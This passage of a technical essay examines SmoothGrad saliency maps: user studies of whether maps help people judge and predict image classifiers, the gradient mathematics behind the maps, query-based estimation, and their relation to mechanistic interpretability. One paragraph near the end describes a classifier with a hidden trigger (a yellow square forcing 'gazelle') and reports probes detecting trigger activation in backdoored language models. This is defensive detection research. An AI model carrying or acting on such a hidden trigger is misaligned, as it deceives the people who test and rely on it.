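The reference answer is only approximate, because a network that does well without captions can use the image but may still use the caption when there is one. This matters less for the network trained with random words, since the words never helped it predict the label. Yet people who saw that network's maps for cabs perceived no difference in importance between the image and the caption.

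An experiment with people tests both the saliency maps and how people read them, so a poor result could be due to either. Suppose a map has values of 5 at 2,000 caption pixels and 0.5 at 48,000 image pixels. Each caption pixel is ten times as bright, but the image has the larger total, 24,000 against 10,000. A viewer who judges by brightness and one who judges by the total will give opposite answers about which part mattered more to the classifier.

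### Judging defective models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds, and maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

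One classifier was sound, another had learned to recognise backgrounds instead of dogs, a third had trained on wrong labels, and a fourth had random weights in its top layer. In the last condition, the classifier had to label breeds it had never been trained to recognise.

With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for the sound classifier and 2 for both the one that used backgrounds and the one trained on wrong labels. People gave different reasons for rejecting these two. For the classifier trained on wrong labels, they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions. They also rejected the classifier with the random top layer because of its predictions, and rarely mentioned the maps. This is sensible, since anyone who knows what a beagle looks like can tell that a classifier is faulty if it labels one a pug.

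The maps mattered more for the classifier that used backgrounds. Most participants said its maps did not highlight the part they expected, but they didn't reject it as firmly as the other defective classifiers, and some recommended it. In the later study of unknown shortcuts, SmoothGrad maps likewise lowered the median rating but did not lead to outright rejection.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are familiar, and might behave differently with images they can't judge themselves. The study also had no group without maps, so it cannot show how much the maps added to the predictions.

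### What a fair study must hold fixed

To measure what a saliency map adds, a study should vary only the map. Every group should see the same photographs, predictions and information about the classifier's confidence. If the study compares saliency methods, it should also use the same display settings for each.

A study of whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier should use different people in each group, because someone who makes predictions first without maps and then with them may improve through practice alone. One group should see the saliency maps, another should see no map, and a third should see a similar-looking picture made without the classifier, because any extra picture may make people pay closer attention.

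A study that measures understanding should hide the maps during the test, because they could reveal the classifier's answers. If a program drew an arrow pointing left whenever the classifier answered "wolf" and right whenever it answered "husky", people who saw the arrow would predict every answer without learning anything about how the classifier decides.

The mix of right and wrong answers in the test also affects how well people can predict a classifier. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, people can predict its answers well by naming the animal themselves. If half its answers in the test are wrong, this strategy works only about half the time, no better than guessing between two classes.

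### Predicting the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, met most of these conditions and tested SmoothGrad as a separate method. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. After screening, each task had about 240 participants in eight groups: one for each of six map methods, one without maps, and one with maps computed from the photograph alone.

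Participants studied five example images with the classifier's answers, and some groups also saw saliency maps. All participants then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, though they could look back at the examples. They did this three times, with new examples each time.

The first classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but used the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two plant families by their leaves, a task few participants could have done themselves. The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the answers shown were wrong. The table gives the average share of answers that people predicted correctly over the three tests.

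| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
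| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

This is the best evidence that SmoothGrad maps can help people. Compared with the group without maps, they raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points for the husky classifier and 10 for the leaf classifier, and both gains were statistically significant. Ordinary people learned something from a faithful enough map that they could apply to new images.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested because it was the only one with a significant benefit in two tasks. This ranking reflects consistency rather than the size of the benefit, since Grad-CAM helped far more than SmoothGrad with the husky classifier and only slightly less with the leaves. The study also does not show that smoothing generally makes the plain gradient more useful. SmoothGrad was eight points ahead of the plain gradient in the husky task, level with it for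 leaves and four points behind for foxes.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which areas of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features in those areas matter. The same limitation makes a blurred background hard to identify. People can easily name the snow behind a dog once a map highlights it, but both kinds of fox have ears, so highlighting the ears doesn't show what distinguishes one kind from the other. Colin and colleagues also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, which supports their explanation. However, this correlation comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

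Part of the difficulty may be that people can't tell from a map which question it answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues note in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026) that people often want a comparison, such as why the classifier answered "husky" and not "shih-tzu". A map of the difference between the two fox scores would address the right comparison but would still show only a location.

The same study compared usefulness with deletion scores and found that the scores did not predict which maps would help people. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. A good deletion score therefore can't replace a test with people. The result doesn't show that more faithful maps are less useful, because deletion tests have serious faults.

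### Small gains and losses

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller benefit, using LRP maps rather than SmoothGrad. In the study, 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples and the network's answers. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples.

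The group with maps predicted 60.7% of the classifier's answers correctly, and the group without them 55.1%. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. People with maps were no more confident than people without them.

Someone who always answered that the network would report the animal would have scored higher than either group. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, and missed it in the other four, so this strategy would have been right 71% of the time. The examples were a clue to it, because the network had reported the animal in 9 of every 12.

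People were worst at predicting the network's answer when the network was wrong. Across both groups, they predicted its answer correctly for 79.4% of the photographs it got right, but for only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be correct 67.3% of the time, but it was correct only 42.9% of the time.

The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. Its wording suggests these figures are for the group with maps, which fits the overall averages. If so, the group without maps scored about 45% and 30%, and most of the maps' benefit came from images where the network missed the animal.

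Maps also changed what people thought the network used. Localised features such as ears or legs made up 84% of the features that participants with maps listed as important, compared with 55% for those without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. A map can't highlight overall contrast or lighting as such, so it may draw attention away from them even when they matter.

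In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) found that seeing maps made people worse at predicting a classifier's errors. Online workers saw a misclassified photograph with its correct label and guessed from five options which wrong label the classifier had given. Some also saw five maps together: one from SmoothGrad, one from Grad-CAM and three from a method that searches for a small region sufficient to preserve the output.

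In the first experiment, workers were 81% accurate without maps and 73% accurate with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same photographs in both conditions but different workers in each, and accuracy was again lower with maps, at 63% compared with 73% without them. Because the workers saw all the maps together, the results don't show whether SmoothGrad helped, harmed or made no difference.

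In the second experiment, accuracy fell most for two kinds of error. It fell from 84% to 66% when the classifier had confused similar-looking objects, and from 59% to 41% when the setting had misled it, for example when it labeled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there wasn't one.

The task's design may explain part of this. The four false options were random ImageNet classes, so the classifier's wrong label often stood out as the one that resembled the object. People could find it by common sense, without knowing anything about the classifier. The experiment shows that seeing five maps can distract people from a good guess, but it is weaker evidence that maps give people false beliefs about the classifier.

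### Sixty-eight studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. SmoothGrad appeared in about a fifth of them and Grad-CAM in more than half, so the overall results apply more to saliency maps in general than to SmoothGrad.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with no maps. Among those 47, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The percentages total more than 100% because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another, so 55.3% is not the probability that a map will help. The percentages also don't reflect the size of each effect, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

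Several studies in the review found that maps make people more likely to agree with a classifier, even when it is wrong. A study that measures only overall accuracy can miss this effect. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images. Without maps, people accept 70 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. With maps, they accept 78 right answers and 18 wrong ones. In both cases, they correctly judge whether the classifier is right on 80 of the 100 images.

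| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 80 | 96 |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 80 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 2 |

Trust, measured by acceptance, has risen and overall accuracy is unchanged, but people now catch only a fifth as many errors. Experts can have this problem too. Müller describes a study by Sayres and others in which doctors graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Maps improved their accuracy when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in some healthy eyes.

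Whether maps help depends strongly on the task. They helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or fault in the classifier. They also helped people learn which features a classifier used to tell similar categories apart, and learn to recognise such categories themselves. They rarely helped when people only had to classify a medical scan or an image of an everyday object. Most studies that did find a benefit there compared people's performance with random guessing, a very weak baseline.

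The effect of the classifier's accuracy also depended on the task. Maps usually helped people judge or predict the classifier more when its answer was wrong, but helped them classify the image themselves only when its answer was right. Müller explains that a map can help people judge or predict the classifier by showing that it relied on the wrong part of the image, but to help people classify the image, the map has to direct them to the right part.

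People did not reliably perform better with better maps. In one experiment, they estimated ages from faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. Müller suggests that map quality matters little when the task doesn't depend on knowing where to look. Most people can find the wrinkles in a face without a map, but they can't determine from a map of the wrinkles whether the person is 45 or 55.

Most participants in the reviewed studies were laypeople, and only 5.9% of the studies recruited AI experts. In interviews, professional developers said that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a classifier was using, especially when it had made a mistake. But some developers also showed confirmation bias. They stopped looking for other faults after finding an apparent one in a few examples, and it was not always clear whether that fault affected the rest of the dataset.

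## Do SmoothGrad maps ignore how the model works inside?

A developer who finds a suspicious patch on a map still has to work out what the network does with it. Critics often object that SmoothGrad can't help with this, because saliency maps depend on inputs and ignore the model's internal mechanisms. This objection combines three claims. The first, that a map depends only on the image, is false. The second, that it depends only on how the model's outputs respond to images, is true, and for some purposes this is an advantage. The third, that it shows where a classifier is sensitive but not what the classifier detects there or how it uses that information, is mostly true, though much of that omission has little to do with the inside of the network.

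### The trained weights are in the map

If a map depended only on the image, every network and every class would get the same one. But SmoothGrad gives different maps for "monkey" and "spoon" in the same photograph, and its maps change when random numbers replace the weights. The formula for the gradient explains why. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, backpropagation computes

$$\nabla S_c(x) = W_1^{\top} D_1\, W_2^{\top} D_2\, v_c$$

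Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights of the two hidden layers, and $v_c$ holds the weights that turn the last layer's features into the score for class $c$. The matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ contain a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Every layer's weights appear in the product, while the image affects it only by determining which ReLUs are on, as in the edge example. For a plain weighted sum, the map depends only on the weights and is the same for every image, which is the opposite of the claim.

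Imprecise accounts of the randomization tests may have helped spread the claim. Bau (2024) reports in *Salience Maps*, a chapter of an online course, that gradient-based maps look nearly the same after the top layer's weights are scrambled. In the tests, this was true of Guided Backpropagation but not of the plain gradient.

Backpropagation passes through the whole network, but only the overall slope reaches the map. The formula multiplies the layers' slopes together, and different layers can give the same product. For example, a chain of two weights, 2 and 3, has a slope of 6, and so does a chain of 1 and 6.

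### Two networks with the same map

If two networks give the same class scores for every possible image, those scores have the same slopes, so the networks' SmoothGrad maps are identical. Matching probabilities are not enough, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the maps if that amount varies with the image. The scores must also match on the noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages over, not just on photographs.

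For example, suppose two networks each take two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and return the larger value. One computes $a + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$, which starts from $a$ and adds the difference if $b$ is larger. The other computes $b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$. Suppose also that an image has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, and the noise level is 0.1.

| | $a + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$ | $b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
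| Output of the hidden unit | 0 | 0.2 |
| Noisy copies in which the hidden unit is on | 8% | 92% |
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | (0.92, 0.08) | (0.92, 0.08) |

The slope with respect to $a$ is 1 whenever $a$ is the larger pixel and 0 otherwise, whichever network does the calculation. The SmoothGrad entry for $a$ is therefore the probability that $a$ is still larger after the noise:

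$$P(0.8 + z_1 > 0.6 + z_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The hidden unit is usually off in one network and usually on in the other, and nothing in the map shows this.

Exact ties are an exception for the plain gradient. If both pixels equal 0.7, the input to the ReLU is exactly 0, where the ReLU has no single slope. Software commonly uses a slope of 0 there, so backpropagation returns (1, 0) for the first formula and (0, 1) for the second, even though both compute the same function. SmoothGrad gives (0.5, 0.5) for both, because the added noise almost never leaves the pixels exactly tied.

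### Computing the map without the weights

As the covariance formula for SmoothGrad implies, someone with no access to the weights can estimate the map by running the classifier. Stein's lemma, an identity that Ye and Farnia use in their proofs, puts that formula in a convenient form:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla S_c(x+z)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[S_c(x+z)\, z]$$

The left side is the SmoothGrad map. To estimate the right side, a program adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each, multiplies each score by that copy's noise pattern, averages the results and divides by $\sigma^2$. If brightening a pixel tends to raise the score, that pixel's positive noise values are multiplied by higher scores on average than its negative ones, so the average for that pixel is positive.

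Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, prove the identity by integration by parts. With a single pixel, let $p(z)$ be the bell curve, whose slope is $p'(z) = -z\,p(z)/\sigma^2$. Then

$$\int S'(x+z)\,p(z)\,dz = -\int S(x+z)\,p'(z)\,dz = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int S(x+z)\,z\,p(z)\,dz$$

The boundary term vanishes because the bell curve falls towards zero much faster than a ReLU network's score can grow.

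The proof requires a score without jumps. The two calculations therefore agree for ReLU networks, whose scores have corners but no jumps, and can disagree for a model built from decision trees. If such a model's score is 0 when a pixel is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above, the slope is 0 on both sides, so averaging slopes over noisy copies gives 0. At a pixel value of 0.4 and a noise level of 0.1, the query method instead converges to 2.4, the true slope of the smoothed score. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, give this flexibility as one reason to estimate gradients from queries. They also warn that the estimates have the same weakness under saturation as exact gradients, so their method averages estimated gradients along a path from a baseline image, as Integrated Gradients does with exact ones.

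Estimating a SmoothGrad map from the model's outputs alone takes many queries. In the two-pixel example, a single query gives an estimate for $a$ with a standard deviation of about 8, so reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 680,000 queries. Subtracting the clean image's score from every result cuts this to about 17,000 and leaves the expected value unchanged, because the noise averages zero. Backpropagation needs about 720 noisy copies to reach the same error.

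The error grows with the number of pixels, because the noise in every other pixel also changes the score. For a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values, the error after $n$ queries is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the length of the map, even with the clean score subtracted. With 150,528 values and 10,000 queries, the error is nearly four times as long as the map. On real networks, Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between their estimate and the gradient from backpropagation was 11.4% with 10,000 copies and 20.5% with 100,000. Because they compared against the unsmoothed gradient, some of the difference may come from smoothing rather than sampling error.

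Adding noise only inside a randomly placed rectangle in each copy improved the estimate. When the rectangle covered a tenth of the image, the similarity reached 38.5%. However, noise in part of the image defines a different average from noise everywhere, so the result is not quite a SmoothGrad map. A rough estimate was evidently good enough for the deletion tests, in which query-based versions of SmoothGrad scored slightly better than backpropagated ones on all four networks (for example, 12.4 against 13.9 for ResNet-18, where lower is better).

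### Where, but not what or how

The short interpretability essay *Why mechanistic?* objects that saliency maps themselves need explaining, because a map that marks a patch of an image doesn't show which features within the patch caused it to be marked.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-Vision, a model that answers questions about images, which of two cars was slower. It wrongly chose the left one, and their map highlighted the left car and almost nothing else. The map shows that the answer was sensitive to the left car, but not why. A model that understood speed and misjudged this car could produce the same map, and so could a model that always chose the car on the left. Their conclusion that the model can't understand speed well from an image is therefore a guess about how it works inside.

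The numbers behind a heatmap do contain some information about what the classifier responds to, though the usual display throws it away. Take four pixels in a row and two scores, one for brightness and one for stripes:

$$S_{\text{bright}} = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4, \qquad S_{\text{stripes}} = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$$

Their SmoothGrad maps are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Both look like a uniformly bright patch when displayed as absolute values, but the second shows the stripes if the signs are kept. Keeping separate values for red, green and blue can likewise show that making a patch redder would raise the score.

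This works as long as the feature is close to one fixed pattern. To recognise fur, a classifier has to respond to many different arrangements of light and dark hairs. The slopes at one photograph describe only its response to small changes in one arrangement, so they can't show whether it would recognise fur in the others.

A map also leaves out how pixels combine. For an image in which both pixels equal 1, SmoothGrad returns (1, 1) for both the score $a + b$ and the score $a \times b$, at every noise level. The slope of $a + b$ is 1 for each pixel. The slope of $a \times b$ is $b$ with respect to $a$ and $a$ with respect to $b$, and both average 1 over the noisy copies.

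| | Both pixels at 1 | $b$ set to 0 | Both set to 0 | SmoothGrad at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| $a \times b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |

Each pixel contributes to the sum on its own, but to the product only in combination with the other. So a classifier that needs both a beak and a wing could get the same map as one that adds up separate evidence from each. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) addresses this with Integrated Hessians, which gives each pair of inputs its own number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 11 billion such pairs, so a person could inspect the results only for a small number of larger regions.

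The map doesn't show intermediate features because each entry adds up the contributions that pass through them. In the invented network with two features and five pixels, the beak's entry of 6 was the sum of 2 through one feature and 4 through the other. A network that got all 6 from a single beak detector would have the same entry.

Only one of these omissions, the intermediate features, requires looking inside the network. A researcher can test whether the beak's colour matters by recolouring it and running the classifier, and whether the beak and wing interact by hiding each one alone and then both. Like SmoothGrad, these experiments use only the classifier's outputs. SmoothGrad misses the answers because it reduces the classifier's behaviour around an image to one slope per pixel value, not because it ignores internal mechanisms.

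### Should an explanation depend on the implementation?

Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to ignore how a network is built. Under their axiom of implementation invariance, two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already proposed the idea and listed DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation among the methods that violate it.

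Their main argument is that networks often have more weights than they need, so many settings of the weights produce the same function. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged, as does swapping two hidden units along with their connections. Training can end at any of these settings by chance, and an explanation of a decision shouldn't depend on which one. *Explaining Explanations* similarly argues that without the axiom, attributions may encode unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decisions. Theoretical work on Integrated Gradients now treats the axiom as standard. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) includes it among the axioms common to game-theoretic attribution methods. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) builds it into the definitions but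 notes that one could design attribution methods that depend on the implementation.

Gradients satisfy the axiom because of the chain rule. Multiplying the slopes of the steps in a calculation gives the slope of the whole, no matter how the network divides the calculation into steps. DeepLIFT and LRP pass importance back through the layers by other rules, so their results can depend on how the calculation is divided. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* found that rewriting a network without changing its function could make LRP assign importance to parts of the image with no connection to the output.

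Guided Backpropagation has the same problem, as two ways of computing $a - b$ show. One network subtracts the pixels directly. The other splits $b$ into its positive and negative parts:

$$a - \text{ReLU}(b) + \text{ReLU}(-b)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. At $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give (1, −1) for either network. Guided Backpropagation also gives (1, −1) for the direct subtraction. In the second network, the signal passed back to ReLU($b$) is −1, and the method discards negative signals, so the map is (1, 0). That map gives $b$ no importance, although raising $b$ lowers the score as fast as raising $a$ increases it. Guided Backpropagation's dependence on the internals introduces an error here and adds no information about the mechanism. So a critic who rejects SmoothGrad for ignoring internals can't prefer another method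 just because it depends on them.

For many purposes, people need to know only how a classifier behaves. A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier will fail on X-rays without lettering needs to know how the score changes when the lettering is removed. The answer is the same for any two networks with the same scores, even if their hidden units differ.

The defence weakens when someone plans to change the network. Deleting the hidden unit from $a + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$ leaves a network that always returns $a$, while deleting it from $b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$ leaves one that always returns $b$. Anyone who wants to shrink a network, or remove one unwanted behaviour without disturbing the rest, has to know which kind of network it is, and no pixel map can show this.

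A second reason to look inside a classifier is that nobody can observe all of its behaviour. People can normally compare two classifiers only on a finite set of tests, and two that agree on all of them may still work in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on internal mechanisms, argues that this can be true even of models with identical behaviour. Taken literally, that can't be right, because two image classifiers that agreed on every possible image would fail on the same ones, and neither could be more brittle.

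Suppose a classifier answers "gazelle" whenever a small yellow square appears in the corner of an image, and otherwise behaves normally. As with the hospital tag, the map of a photograph without the square gives no hint of this trigger, and testing outputs would reveal it only if somebody tried an image with the square. The weights always contain the trigger, so researchers studying the model's internals could in principle find it without such an image. Barez and colleagues describe a related result for language models trained with a hidden trigger. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. However, the trigger was present in the input when it was active, so the result doesn't show that researchers can find a trigger when it is dormant.

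### Gradients at internal layers

Nothing restricts the gradient to pixels. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* describes a general recipe that splits the network in two:

$$f_{\text{full}}(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

The program runs the image through the lower part, $f_{\text{pre}}$, as preprocessing, then applies an attribution method to the upper part, treating the resulting activations as the input. Grad-CAM does this at a late layer, which is why Bau describes it as attributing importance to high-level features rather than pixels. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* similarly extends Integrated Gradients to internal neurons.

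This separates some of the contributions that the pixel map added together. In the invented beak example, the derivatives at the two features give weights of 2 and 1, and combining these with each feature's slopes at the beak splits the total of 6 into 2 and 4. For the two networks that compute the larger pixel, multiplying the hidden unit's output by the slope of the score with respect to it gives a contribution of 0 in one network and 0.2 in the other. The attributions therefore differ even though the networks' scores are identical. Someone asking about internal parts wants to see this difference, so implementation invariance is the wrong requirement for that question.

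Using SmoothGrad this way requires deciding where to add the noise. The lower layers transform noise added to the pixels before it reaches the chosen layer. Noise added directly to the activations is independent across units and may produce combinations of activations that no image would cause. The two methods average gradients over different inputs to the upper layers, so they can rank the same features differently.

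The parts highlighted in an internal map may also have no obvious meaning. If the map shows that unit 212 provided most of the evidence for "gazelle", someone still has to find out what unit 212 responds to. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at once. They can then attribute the classifier's output to those features instead of to neurons.

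Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it works with a model's internals and tests causes by intervening on them. By this standard, a gradient at a hidden unit gives a prediction that still needs to be tested. In $b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$, the hidden unit contributes 0.2, and deleting it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, as predicted. In a deep network, the prediction can fail because other units respond to the change, so researchers delete or replace the activation and measure the effect.

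### Where surveys place saliency maps

The 2026 reviews mostly distinguish between showing which inputs matter and explaining how the model processes them. Barez and colleagues write that attribution methods do the first but not necessarily the second. They recommend the methods for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider them insufficient on their own for explaining the internal computation. They also note that the methods overlap with mechanistic work when researchers apply them to internal layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that a saliency map "may reveal sensitivity without explaining mechanism". Earlier papers made similar distinctions. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, classify SmoothGrad as "input interpretability", as opposed to "internal interpretability". Zou,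 Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, say that saliency maps give limited insight into a network's internal representations.

*Position* (Karimi, 2026), which argues that explaining AI is a problem of finding causes, instead groups saliency maps with mechanistic interpretability as methods for asking "how" a model turns inputs into outputs. Both classifications can be defended, because "how" can mean which inputs the output depends on or which steps produce it. A SmoothGrad map shows roughly which inputs the output depends on, but it doesn't show the steps.

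### Explanations of mechanisms also need checking

Access to the internals doesn't by itself produce an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that we can always give a complete account of a network's decision by recording every operation it carried out on the input. This record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. For a ResNet-50, it would contain about four billion multiplications per image, and nobody would learn much from reading it. A useful account has to leave out details, and like a saliency map, it can leave out the wrong ones.

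Barez and colleagues list several ways this happens. An analysis may find one pathway that affects the output and miss others that have the same effect. Many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may have no causal role in the model. Circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, may include only part of the computation. Researchers may also locate a mechanism correctly and still be unable to control the behaviour, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

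Zou and colleagues doubt that circuits could fully explain networks even in principle. They cite evidence that ResNets, the image classifiers in many of the SmoothGrad experiments, keep working surprisingly well after losing entire layers. This robustness makes circuits harder to test, though it doesn't rule them out. If a second pathway takes over when researchers delete the first, the first looks unimportant. Deletion tests of saliency maps have the same problem when two parts of an image carry the same information.

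Palumbo and colleagues add that researchers have mostly judged mechanistic explanations by ad hoc standards. They propose treating an explanation as a simplified program that runs alongside the network, with a translation between the network's activations and the program's symbols. Four axioms then say what must match, up to a small rate of error:

- Each step of the program, given the network's own activations in translation, gives the same result as the corresponding part of the network.
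- The program run from the start agrees with the network at every stage.
- Replacing one part of the network with the corresponding step of the program leaves the final output unchanged.
- Replacing everything up to a given point with the program also leaves it unchanged.

Checking each step separately is not enough because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps matches the network 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten match only about 60% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues observe that a well-known earlier analysis of a small network that learned modular addition provided evidence about separate components but not about the accumulated error.

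They tested their axioms on that network and on their own small transformer, which decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. Its early layers turn the formula into a list of clauses, and its later layers evaluate the formula with different variables set to true or false. This explanation satisfied the axioms, and checking it only required counting mismatches on a sample of test formulas. But the axioms require an explanation to use discrete symbols. Logical formulas already contain suitable ones, but for a photograph of a bird, someone would first have to choose the symbols and show that the network uses them.
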